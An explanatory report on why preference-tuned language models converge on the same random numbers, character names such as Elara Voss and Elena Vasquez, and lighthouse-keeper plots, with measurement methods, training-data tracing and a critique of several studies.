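# Why preference-tuned language models converge on the same names, numbers and story elements

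## Preference tuning and how favoured answers are measured

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The versions in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have had further training to follow instructions. When a request has many acceptable answers, these versions tend to concentrate their probability on one or a few, which they return again and again. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term borrowed from an older kind of generative model. A favoured item is a name, number, colour or story element that a model returns far more often than it would appear in a fair draw or in human usage.

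Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 10, and it returned 7 in 97% of the calls. When the range was 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of the calls. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts as simple as "Write a story", and more than half of the stories featured a lighthouse. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that the full name Elena Vasquez appeared at a rate of 73% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that the rate fell steadily in later Claude models.

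A user who asks a model once for a number or a story has no reason to object to a 7 or a lighthouse. The repetition shows up only when someone makes the same request many times and counts the answers.

### How developers train a chat model

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions like those on a quiz page.

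Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers, again by next-token prediction.

Preference tuning then replaces examples with comparisons. People or another AI model compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) outlines one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization raises the probability of the kinds of answer that score well. A KL penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting distribution. Direct preference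 optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on stored pairs of answers, so that the better answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

Many recent models go through a further stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program tests each answer and uses the result as the reward. For instance, it may compare the answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run code the model wrote. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through base training, SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Its developers released the whole pipeline, so researchers can measure the model after each stage.

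Other developers skip or merge stages. Jang and colleagues point out that the public description of Mistral-7B-v0.3 mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had RLHF and Qwen2.5-7B had DPO among several stages. "Instruction-tuned" therefore covers any model after all its post-training, with or without preference tuning. A difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version does not by itself show that preference tuning caused it.

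Early observers mistakenly assumed that text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model, had been trained with RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a report from the AI safety company Conjecture that also circulated on forums, compared it with OpenAI's base model davinci. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean to 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily to 97. Asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model replied almost every time that there was no one answer. The report's title originally ended with the words "due to RLHF", but a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, said that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. A reader's reply cited OpenAI's account of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. RLHF may still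 have had an indirect effect, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier tuned models, and if RLHF had shaped any of those, fine-tuning could have copied their collapsed answers. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the collapse stronger in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF. In later academic work on fiction, Hamilton sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used the names Amara, Rachel and Mary whatever kind of author the prompt described.

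### The answer distribution and temperature

Given a fixed prompt and no earlier conversation, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities form the answer distribution, and each reply is a draw from it. Most researchers estimate the distribution by asking many times and counting the answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed it directly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each integer, Ansari multiplied together the probabilities of the tokens that spell it, then multiplied by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the figure for "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as 17. Ansari checked the method against 5,000 sampled replies from the small model Qwen3-0.6B on the range 1 to 30. The most likely answer, 15, had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency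 of 0.587.

Temperature is a setting that changes the distribution at the moment of drawing. The model produces a raw score, or logit, z for each candidate token, and the probability of drawing token i at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all candidates j. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own distribution. As T approaches 0, the top candidate comes out every time. Above 1 the distribution flattens. The same operation can be written as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again add up to 1.

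A higher temperature would help with a mild skew, but it is not a practical fix for severe mode collapse. Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it output A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks the top two logits were more than 14 nats apart (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), which means odds of about 1.2 million to one. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be near 17 to produce it. OpenAI's interface stops at 2, and at that setting the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely, along with the neglected sensible answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 barely changed the replies of text-davinci-002, and that at 1.9 they soon became incoherent.

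### What counts as too often

When a model is asked for a random number from 1 to N, the correct distribution is known, because a fair draw gives each number a probability of 1/N. However, uneven answers might reflect how a person would name a number, since people don't pick uniformly. *Mysteries of mode collapse* therefore also tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and the rolls that text-davinci-002 reported were still biased.

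There is no correct rate at which stories should contain a lighthouse, so the only available standard is what people write. Hamilton and Mimno used 2,700 contemporary novels and 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. "Elias" is about 900 times more frequent in the generated stories than in the novels. However, the novels come from many authors who each set out to write something different, while the generated stories all answer five nearly identical requests. This mismatch must inflate the ratio somewhat, though it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 900. Names can also be compared with civil birth registries, but those record what parents choose for their children, and novelists choose names with other aims.

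Where a target distribution exists, the usual measure is total variation distance (TV), half the summed absolute difference between two distributions P and Q:

TV = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. For the model that returns 7 in 97% of draws from 1 to 10, 7 has an excess of 0.87 over its fair probability of 0.10. The other nine numbers together have a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.90, a shortfall of 0.87. TV is half the sum of the excess and the shortfall, so it is also 0.87. How the last 3% is divided among the nine doesn't matter, because none of them can reach 0.10. TV can be read as the share of probability that would have to move to other answers to match the target. Against a uniform target over N options, TV can be at most 1 − 1/N, which is 0.90 here, because even a model that always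 returns 7 overlaps with the target on the 0.10 that 7 should have.

Estimating TV from samples overstates it, especially when a study makes few calls over a wide range. A fair generator called 200 times on the numbers 1 to 100 would show a TV of about 0.27 by chance, compared with about 0.03 for 200 coin flips. Ansari's computed distributions avoid this error, and they also make it possible to measure how much of the concentration comes from the software that draws the tokens. Chat services often discard the least likely tokens before drawing (top-p sampling). At temperature 1 and on the range 1 to 30, Ansari found that keeping only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the probability, added a median of 0.035 to TV. Nearly all of the concentration in those models was therefore present before any tokens were discarded.

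Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without reference to a target:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

With natural logarithms, a fair draw from ten numbers has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30 nats. The model that returns 7 in 97% of draws has an entropy of 0.20 nats if the other 3% spreads evenly. The difference, 2.10 nats, is the entropy deficit that Ansari reports alongside TV. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely answers, which is 1.2 for this model and ten for a fair draw. Entropy does not depend on which answer is the favourite, so it is zero for a model that always returns 7 and also for one that always returns 3.

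Character names in stories call for a measure that works on plain counts and needs no target. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the collision probability, which they call the Slop Ratio: the chance that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories share a name. If the set has N characters and name i belongs to c(i) of them, then

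collision probability = Σ c(i)(c(i) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The formula holds because the first character drawn has name i with probability c(i)/N, and the second then matches with probability (c(i) − 1)/(N − 1). Suppose ten characters include four Elaras, three Eliases and three whose names occur once. The collision probability is (4×3 + 3×2)/(10×9) = 0.20, the same as for a very large cast that shared five names equally. Ecologists call this quantity Simpson's index and use it to measure the concentration of species. Calculating it requires no list of suspect names, so a new favourite raises it as readily as a familiar one. It does require a rule for what counts as the same name, since Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne match by first name but not by full name.

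### Repetition and agreement

All of these figures can be calculated from one model's answers alone, in which case a high figure shows that the model repeats itself, not that it agrees with other models. For example, GPT-4o returned heads in 85% of the coin flips that Jang and colleagues requested. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always returns tails when the prompt is in English, though it shifts to heads in French. Two GPT-4o replies therefore match with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75, and two Claude replies to English prompts match nearly always, but a GPT-4o reply matches a Claude reply only about 15% of the time. Two fair coins would match half the time, so the models agree with each other less often than chance even though each repeats itself more often than chance. The 15%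 is a rough figure because the two studies worded their prompts differently.

Models from a single developer can diverge just as far. Ansari found that, on the range 1 to 30, Google's instruction-tuned gemma-3-4b put practically all its probability on 17, while the smaller gemma-3-1b put practically all of its on 15. The total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is close to 1.

Pooled percentages don't show whether several models favour a name or only one does. Hamilton and Mimno took 5,000 stories from each of four models, so a name that one model used in every story and the other three never used would still appear in 25% of the total. Their results for names were close to this, with most of the Eliases coming from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most of the Maras from GPT-5.4-Mini and most of the Elaras from OLMo. The models did agree on the lighthouse, which was common in stories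 from all four, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

For longer answers, where exact matches are rare, researchers measure similarity of meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and, for each request, examined groups of the 50 most similar answers. Each group contained answers from about eight models on average, whereas it would contain answers from only one if every model resembled only itself. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object to the baseline used elsewhere in that work, which compares answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two replies to a request for a metaphor about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a reply about something else, whether people or models wrote them. They argue that much of the reported similarity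 comes from this effect. Some similarity remains after they allow for it, and they leave open whether that is enough to justify the term "hivemind".

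## Character names that recur in generated fiction

### Elara Voss

The name Elara Voss seems hardly to have existed before chatbots did. In *Who is Elara Voss?* (2025), the journalist Max Read searched American public records and found no person with that name. He also found no character with it in any book published before 2023. The earliest use he could find online dates from August 2023, when an account devoted to AI storytelling posted a sketch of a physicist and AI researcher called Dr. Elara Voss. Two years later, Amazon was selling 62 books credited to an Elara Voss, including romance novels, word-search collections and a travel guide to Kraków. Hundreds more self-published books had a character with that name. Read's search could have missed an obscure novel, but a few missed uses would not explain hundreds of books in two years.

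Elara is a figure in Greek mythology and a moon of Jupiter, and 208 American girls received the name in a recent year, according to Nameberry's *Elara*. Laura Wattenberg, who studies naming trends, made it her Name of the Year for 2025 because it was so rare among people and so common in generated text, as VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* reports. Because the name predates language models, a human author may have chosen it for a character in a new novel, but the full name Elara Voss very probably comes from a model.

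Sales listings show how widely a name has spread, but not how often any model produces it. Read cites a Reddit user's test in which Gemma, a small Google model, used the name Elara 39 times in three stories and Elias 29 times in four. Those figures count mentions, and a story can easily mention its main character a dozen times, so the 39 mentions may refer to only three characters. The share of stories that contain a name is more informative. In the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, according to IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026).

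### Favourites by model family

In *The Ghost Couple*, Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung measured how often full names appeared in the output of three model families. They wrote 30 prompts for one fictional expert (the single set), 30 for two people (the pair set) and 30 for three (the trio set). The single set includes requests for a short biography of a marine biologist, the lead author of an invented paper, and a plausible name for a cancer researcher. The pair set includes requests for the co-founders of a biotech company and for two scientists with competing theories. Each model version answered each prompt once at temperature 1, in March or May 2026. Each rate is therefore an average over 30 different prompts, not part of an answer distribution for one fixed prompt, and one reply changes it by 3.3 percentage points.

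The single set went to nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most common name differed between the three families. In Claude, it was Elena Vasquez, of the names tracked, with a peak of 20 out of 30 replies (67%) in Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 28 of 30 replies (93%). In GPT, the most common name was Elara Voss, which appeared in 23% of replies from the version that used it most.

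Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only Gemini model in the study, and it ran with its reasoning mode off, so Aris Thorne may not be the most common name across the whole family. When Hamilton and Mimno asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for stories instead of scientists, it mostly produced the name Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found across 20 models and four languages that the most common names depend heavily on the model and the language, which would also fit variation within families.

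When the prompt asked for two people, Claude often paired Marcus Chen with Elena Vasquez. Both names appeared in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies to the pair prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash combined Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its replies. In the five GPT versions that received the pair prompts, Elara Voss had a different partner each time. Only Claude and Gemini received the trio prompts. In 20% of its replies to them, Claude Opus 4 used Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and an Amara surnamed either Okafor or Okonkwo. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, used Elena Vasquez more often but never produced this trio.

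### Whether the names come as a pair

The probabilities for each token depend on everything already in the text, so a second character's name comes from a distribution that the first name has already shifted. For two names A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the first name had no influence on the second, the two names would appear together at a rate equal to the product of their separate rates. Brzozowski and Chung state that the favoured pairs occur together far more often than chance. They give the separate rates for Claude, so the claim can be checked for that model. The table converts their percentages for the pair prompts into replies out of 30, and the last column gives the number of joint appearances expected if the names were independent.

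| Claude version | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Across the versions taken together, Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez appeared together 26 times, compared with about 13 expected if the names were independent. In Opus 4, Marcus Chen appeared in 6 of the 11 replies that contained Elena Vasquez and in only 2 of the 19 that did not. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest joint rate, but this is weak evidence of a link because the difference between its 7 joint appearances and the expected 5.4 could easily be chance.

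Some of this excess may come from the prompts. A faculty list usually needs full names, while a scene between two doctors may use only surnames and titles. If some of the 30 prompts tend to produce full names for everyone, both favourites will appear together under those prompts and be missing under the others, even if neither name influences the other. Repeating one pair prompt several hundred times would separate the two explanations. Gemini's replies can't be checked for a link between the names, because the study gives no separate rate for Lena Petrova. If Aris Thorne appeared in nearly every pair reply, as he did in nearly every single-character reply, the joint rate of 37% would be roughly her own rate whether or not the names were linked.

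The name Marcus Chen is further evidence that the surrounding text matters. Across the nine Claude versions, it appeared in 5 of 270 replies to the single prompts and 38 of 270 replies to the pair prompts. It mostly belonged to a second character. Claude may write a woman's name first and then a man's, in which case Marcus Chen would be its usual name for a man paired with a woman, rather than for a scientist in general.

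Names that tend to appear together make generated texts more alike than a count of single names would suggest. Two stories that share a heroine's name are more likely to share her colleague's name too, whereas independent draws from a wide range of names would usually give the colleague a different one. The link also helps people recognise generated text. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so either name alone proves little, but a website that lists both on its small team of experts is worth checking.

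### Names that depend on the role

Whereas the pair prompts vary the number of characters, Jochen Voss varied the character's role, after he noticed that Claude kept suggesting his surname. *AI Names* describes how he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character with a given role in a novel and output only the name, repeating each request 100 times. Because the prompt for each role stayed fixed, his counts estimate the model's distribution of answers for that role.

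Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. The true probability of that name could be as low as about 97%, but any other name would still be rare. Names for other roles varied more. The table gives the collision probability between replies for five of these other roles, calculated from the published counts.

| Role | Most frequent full name | Most frequent first name | Collision probability, full names | Collision probability, first names |
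|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | Marcus (100) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley (50) | Eleanor (100) | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | Kira (66) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | Frank (47) | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| The protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | Elena (40) | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The protagonist, the least specific role, has the lowest collision probability, with 55 different full names in 100 replies. A more specific role doesn't always narrow the choice, since a plumber is as specific as a software developer yet received 46 different names. The role does determine which names are available. For example, Frank was never used for a spaceship pilot, nor Kira for a plumber.

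Counting full names misses much of the repetition. Every woman in York was named Eleanor, with 15 different surnames, and 99 of the 100 men in York were named Thomas. Counting first names misses some of it too. All 100 spaceship pilots had a first name beginning with K or Z, and 89 had a surname beginning with V, including Voss, Vance, Vex, Vash and Vornix. A travelling wizard was named Aldric in 52 replies, usually with a surname built from "way" or "wander". A measure that counts only exact matches would treat Kade Vorian and Kael Veyron as unrelated, although to a reader they sound like they follow the same pattern.

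These counts come from one model and one wording, and Jochen Voss does not state the temperature. Still, they show that any study with a fixed set of prompts can miss a name that a similar prompt produces almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never returned Marcus Chen in its 30 replies to the single prompts in *The Ghost Couple*, even though one of those prompts asks for a realistic name for a computer scientist and another for an AI researcher.

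### Changes between model versions

Claude's favourite pair of names, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, became rarer in later models. They appeared together in 23% of pair replies from Sonnet 4, 10% from Sonnet 4.5 and none from Sonnet 4.6. In the Opus models, the rate fell from 20% in Opus 4 to 13% in Opus 4.1 and 3% in Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Sonnet's fall from seven replies in 30 to none is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller changes could be, because 3% is a single reply.

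Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to active suppression when Anthropic releases a new model. The rates for the name Elena Vasquez alone don't fit that explanation well. The text describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses, but the rates in the table are 66, 30, 16, 6, 23, 30, 23, 6 and 10%, in order of release. The text also gives the name's peak rate, in Sonnet 4, as 73% in one place, while the tables have 66% and 67%, which are both 20 out of 30 replies with different rounding.

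Much of that zigzag comes from mixing different lines of models. In the Sonnet line, the name fell from 20 replies in Sonnet 4 to 2 in both later versions. In the Opus line, it appeared in 9 replies in Opus 4, then 5, 9 and 7 in the versions that followed, and 3 in Opus 4.7. With so few prompts, even the difference between 9 and 3 could be chance. When asked for a single expert, Opus 4.5 produced the name exactly as often as Opus 4, which one would not expect if Anthropic had set out to remove it.

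A falling rate also has too many possible causes to show that anyone intended it. Each new version has new training data and new post-training, and either could shift probability from one name to another without anyone having looked at names. A developer might also deliberately train against clichés in general without singling out Elena Vasquez. *The Ghost Couple* offers neither a statement from Anthropic nor training material that penalises the name, either of which would be evidence of suppression. Brzozowski and Chung then treat the suppression as a sign that the names were strong enough for someone to notice, which is circular as long as the decline is the only evidence of suppression.

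Read had predicted something similar for Elara Voss in 2025. He expected the next generation of models to stop using the name because he thought companies selling software for fiction would not want such a visible habit. The full name may have become rarer, but "Elara" was still common in the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected in 2026, mainly because of the open model OLMo.

Elena Rodriguez may have been an earlier favourite. The name appeared in 5 of 30 single replies from Opus 4, in one each from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and in none from later versions. Brzozowski had seen it before, in work on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on text written by Claude, where it recurred as the name of a stock expert in five unrelated subject areas. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the Opus 4 result as a sign that Vasquez replaced Rodriguez. An older default does seem likely, but the evidence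 for when it changed is thin, because it consists of a handful of replies from models released within months of each other. Brzozowski and Chung also mention that Priya replaces Elena as a first name in later Claude output, but they give no rate for it, so it's hard to tell whether the later models spread their choices more widely or settled on names that the study did not track.

Newer Claude models also use fewer stock names on a separate benchmark, NC Bench's *AI-ism character names*. It checks stories from 18 writing scenarios against a list of names typical of AI fiction, and a story with none of them scores 100. In results from early 2026, the average score rose from 90.0 for Claude Opus 4 to 94.7 for Opus 4.5 and 98.9 for Opus 4.6. The Sonnet models rose from 94.4 to 95.8 and then 98.4. Stories lose points in steps of 20, so if each step stands for one listed name, Opus 4 used about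 one listed name per two stories and Opus 4.6 about one per 18.

A fixed list of names can't detect a new favourite, so a rising score is ambiguous. The list may also miss an old favourite. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 on the same benchmark, even though it used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies to Brzozowski and Chung. Either the list omits him or the benchmark's scenarios don't call for the kind of scientist who gets that name. The benchmark also leaves little room to tell models apart, because the average score across all 80 entries is 98.6.

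A search for name tests on models released since summer 2026 found only two stories, both by Claude Opus 5. NC Bench (2026) had the model write a romance about a separated couple who reunite, then ran the same scenario again, and both stories scored 100 for character names. Two stories from one prompt are too few to show whether Opus 5 has a favourite name.

### Books, websites and invented researchers

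Names from older models remain in the text those models produced. On Zenodo, a public repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records listed as published in one of two nonexistent journals. They had searched by journal title, and the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a company that sold supposedly human medical research and named an Elena Vasquez as its founder, until a reporter wrote about it. An earlier 404 Media article traces the name Elias Thorne through self-published books, YouTube videos and fake news sites. Brzozowski and Chung suggest using such names to identify which model wrote a text. Brzozowski told 404 Media that this may not work for long, because developers train new models on web pages that now contain the favourite names of every model family.

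## Settings, professions and plots that recur in generated stories

Generated stories repeat places, jobs and plots as well as names. This repetition appears in Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, which models wrote from minimal prompts and which also supplied the previous section's counts for Elias, Mara and Elara. Other researchers have compared whole generated plots with each other and with plots people wrote from the same starting point.

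### Eleven words in 88% of stories

Hamilton and Mimno generated stories with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family. They gave each model five prompts, 1,000 times each. The prompts were all minor rewordings of "Write a story" or "Tell me a story" and did not specify a genre, a character or a length. The models produced 12.8 million words, an average of 640 per story.

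A typical Gemini story opens with "The lighthouse at the edge of the world did not guide ships" and then introduces Elias, its keeper for forty years. Across the collection, "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To count such words, Hamilton and Mimno built a list from the stories instead of starting with clichés they already knew. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, extracted the settings, professions and characters' first names from each story. Hamilton and Mimno checked that each extract occurred in the story, then split phrases into single words, so "lighthouse keeper" became two entries. For each story, they kept only the word in each category that was most frequent in the whole collection. They also dropped words that only one of the four models had used. This left 247 words for places, 71 names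 and 345 words for professions.

The final step was to decide how many of these 663 words to treat as the core. As the words in a category are added one at a time, starting with the most common, the share of stories that contain at least one of them rises steeply and then flattens. Hamilton and Mimno located the bends in this curve with changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding where a series shifts. Eleven words came before the first bend: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and a single place, the lighthouse. At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3% of the stories. Another 50 words, including "village", "attic" and "Marcus", came before the second bend and raise the coverage to 98%. Nearly half of the stories (49.1%) contain a name, a profession and a place from this longer list.

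The 88.3% figure doesn't show how much the models differ, because a word stayed on the list if a second model used it even slightly. Some professions, like the three names, appear mostly in one model's stories, such as the clockmaker in Gemini's and the librarian in OLMo's. Claude hardly used any of the names, but it mentioned lighthouses more than twice as often as any other model. Only the lighthouse and the keeper are common in all four models' stories.

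Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* overstated these counts, reporting that Elias the lighthouse keeper showed up in two-thirds of the stories. The name Elias occurs in only 26.5% of them. Hamilton and Mimno write that "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" appear in some combination in 66.6% of the stories, which must mean that 66.6% contain at least one of the three words. If 66.6% contained at least two, the separate percentages for the three words would add up to at least 133%, but they add up to 126%.

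### Tracing the words through OLMo's training data

A model might write about lighthouses because they are common in its training text. Most developers keep that text private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for OLMo 3, and Hamilton and Mimno searched it. The table compares how often seven of the eleven core words appear per million words in that data and in Hamilton and Mimno's collection of contemporary novels.

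| Word | Published novels | Web fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data | OLMo's own stories | Stories from all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 27 | 108 |
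| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |

Neither novels nor web text can explain the output. The figures for web fiction are rough, because Hamilton and Mimno used an automatic classifier to identify fiction. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, a quarter of the passages it labelled fiction were something else. That share is probably larger on the web, where much less than half of the text is fiction. Even so, if only a tenth of the text labelled fiction were real fiction, and that tenth contained every Elias, the name's rate would be 40 per million, far below the 2,428 in the output.

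Fiction in the post-training data explains the names better than it explains the lighthouse, the one setting that all four models favour. Elias is about 20 times more common in this fiction than in novels, and Elara, which is almost absent from novels, reaches 108 per million. The rate for lighthouses is only about twice that in novels.

Hamilton and Mimno compare OLMo's training data with the pooled output of all four models, which exaggerates the gap for names that come mainly from Gemini or GPT. Using only OLMo's own stories still leaves a large increase to explain, but its size varies widely by word. Mara is only about 4 times as common in those stories as in the post-training fiction, Elias about 17 times, Elara about 61 times and the lighthouse about 194 times.

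About 3,050 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (3.9%) contain a core word. The share is 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 8.0% in the data for direct preference optimization (DPO) and 10.9% in the data for the final reinforcement learning stage. Counts for stories by Reddit users imply that at most 1.4% of those contain a core word. In one dataset of 1,650 stories, meant for practice with requests that have several constraints, the share is 20.4%.

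This rise from stage to stage suggests that preference tuning favors lighthouses, but doesn't prove it. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred ones. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't train the model to write about them more. Hamilton and Mimno also didn't sample stories from OLMo's base model or its versions between stages, which would have shown when lighthouses became common in the output.

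An average over all post-training stories may also be the wrong comparison. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the stories by topic and found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as crude humour and adult material. Those stories were written in response to requests for particular characters and situations, so they reveal little about how OLMo learned to answer "Write a story". The openings of the few answers to such bare requests matter more. If many of them feature a lighthouse, OLMo may be imitating that part of its data fairly closely. Hamilton and Mimno suspect instead that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and leaves the lighthouse as a safe alternative, but they did not test this.

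Other chat models wrote many of these training stories. Three-quarters of the stories derive from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) quotes an email from Hamilton, who says that 166 of a million WildChat conversations contain the name Elias, in the familiar lighthouse style. Hamilton thinks that later models copied the style and that developers then used those models to generate more training data. If so, some of the preferred stories came from models whose output had already collapsed. Tracing them through OLMo's data would then show how the lighthouse spread, but it would have originated in an earlier model whose training data OpenAI has not published.

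OLMo is also the only one of the four models whose data Hamilton and Mimno could trace, so the source of Gemini's Elias or Claude's lighthouse can only be inferred. All four models were small. Hamilton and Mimno say that larger models in the same families write similar stories and that longer prompts lead to similar behaviour, but they give no figures for either claim.

### Plot events that recur across repeated generations

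Two stories can describe the same event without sharing a word, so word counts miss much of the repetition in plots. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, illustrate this with a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 everything before that ending and collected 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman sent the man down the second street on the left in 50 of them and down the second on the right in 18. He mentioned a bakery as a landmark in 16.

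To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment they stopped the story and had the model write 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained an event equivalent to a given later segment of the story. Xu and colleagues call such a match an echo. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations from the first j segments that echo segment i, the uniqueness score of segment i is

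SG(i) = −Σ λ^j log p(i, j) / Σ λ^j

where both sums run from j = 1 to i − 1 and λ is 0.9. The score is low when many continuations contain the same event. Because λ is below 1, continuations from an early point count for more. It is greater evidence of repetition if a model returns to an event after reading two sentences than if it does so when most of the story has already led there.

Xu and colleagues scored 50 stories from Reddit's writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct wrote from the same prompts. The human texts scored considerably higher in both sets, meaning they were harder to predict from continuations written by a language model. The two models also shared many plot events, since LLaMA-3's stories were nearly as predictable from GPT-4's continuations as from LLaMA-3's own. Switching to GPT-4's continuations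 raised the scores of LLaMA-3's stories by 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, whereas the gap between people and LLaMA-3 was more than 6 points.

That 6-point gap must come largely from human plot events that no continuation contained. It does not mean that models repeat most of their events every time. An event that all 20 continuations from a given starting point repeat contributes 0, and an event that only one repeats contributes 3.0. An event that none repeats contributes 13.8 in the published example, evidently because the calculation replaces a share of zero with one in a million to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In one test, Xu and colleagues built a story by generating 100 candidates for each segment and keeping the most unusual. It scored as high as a human story when judged against 20 continuations, but 6.4 points lower when judged against 100,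 because the larger sample included rarer repeats of its events.

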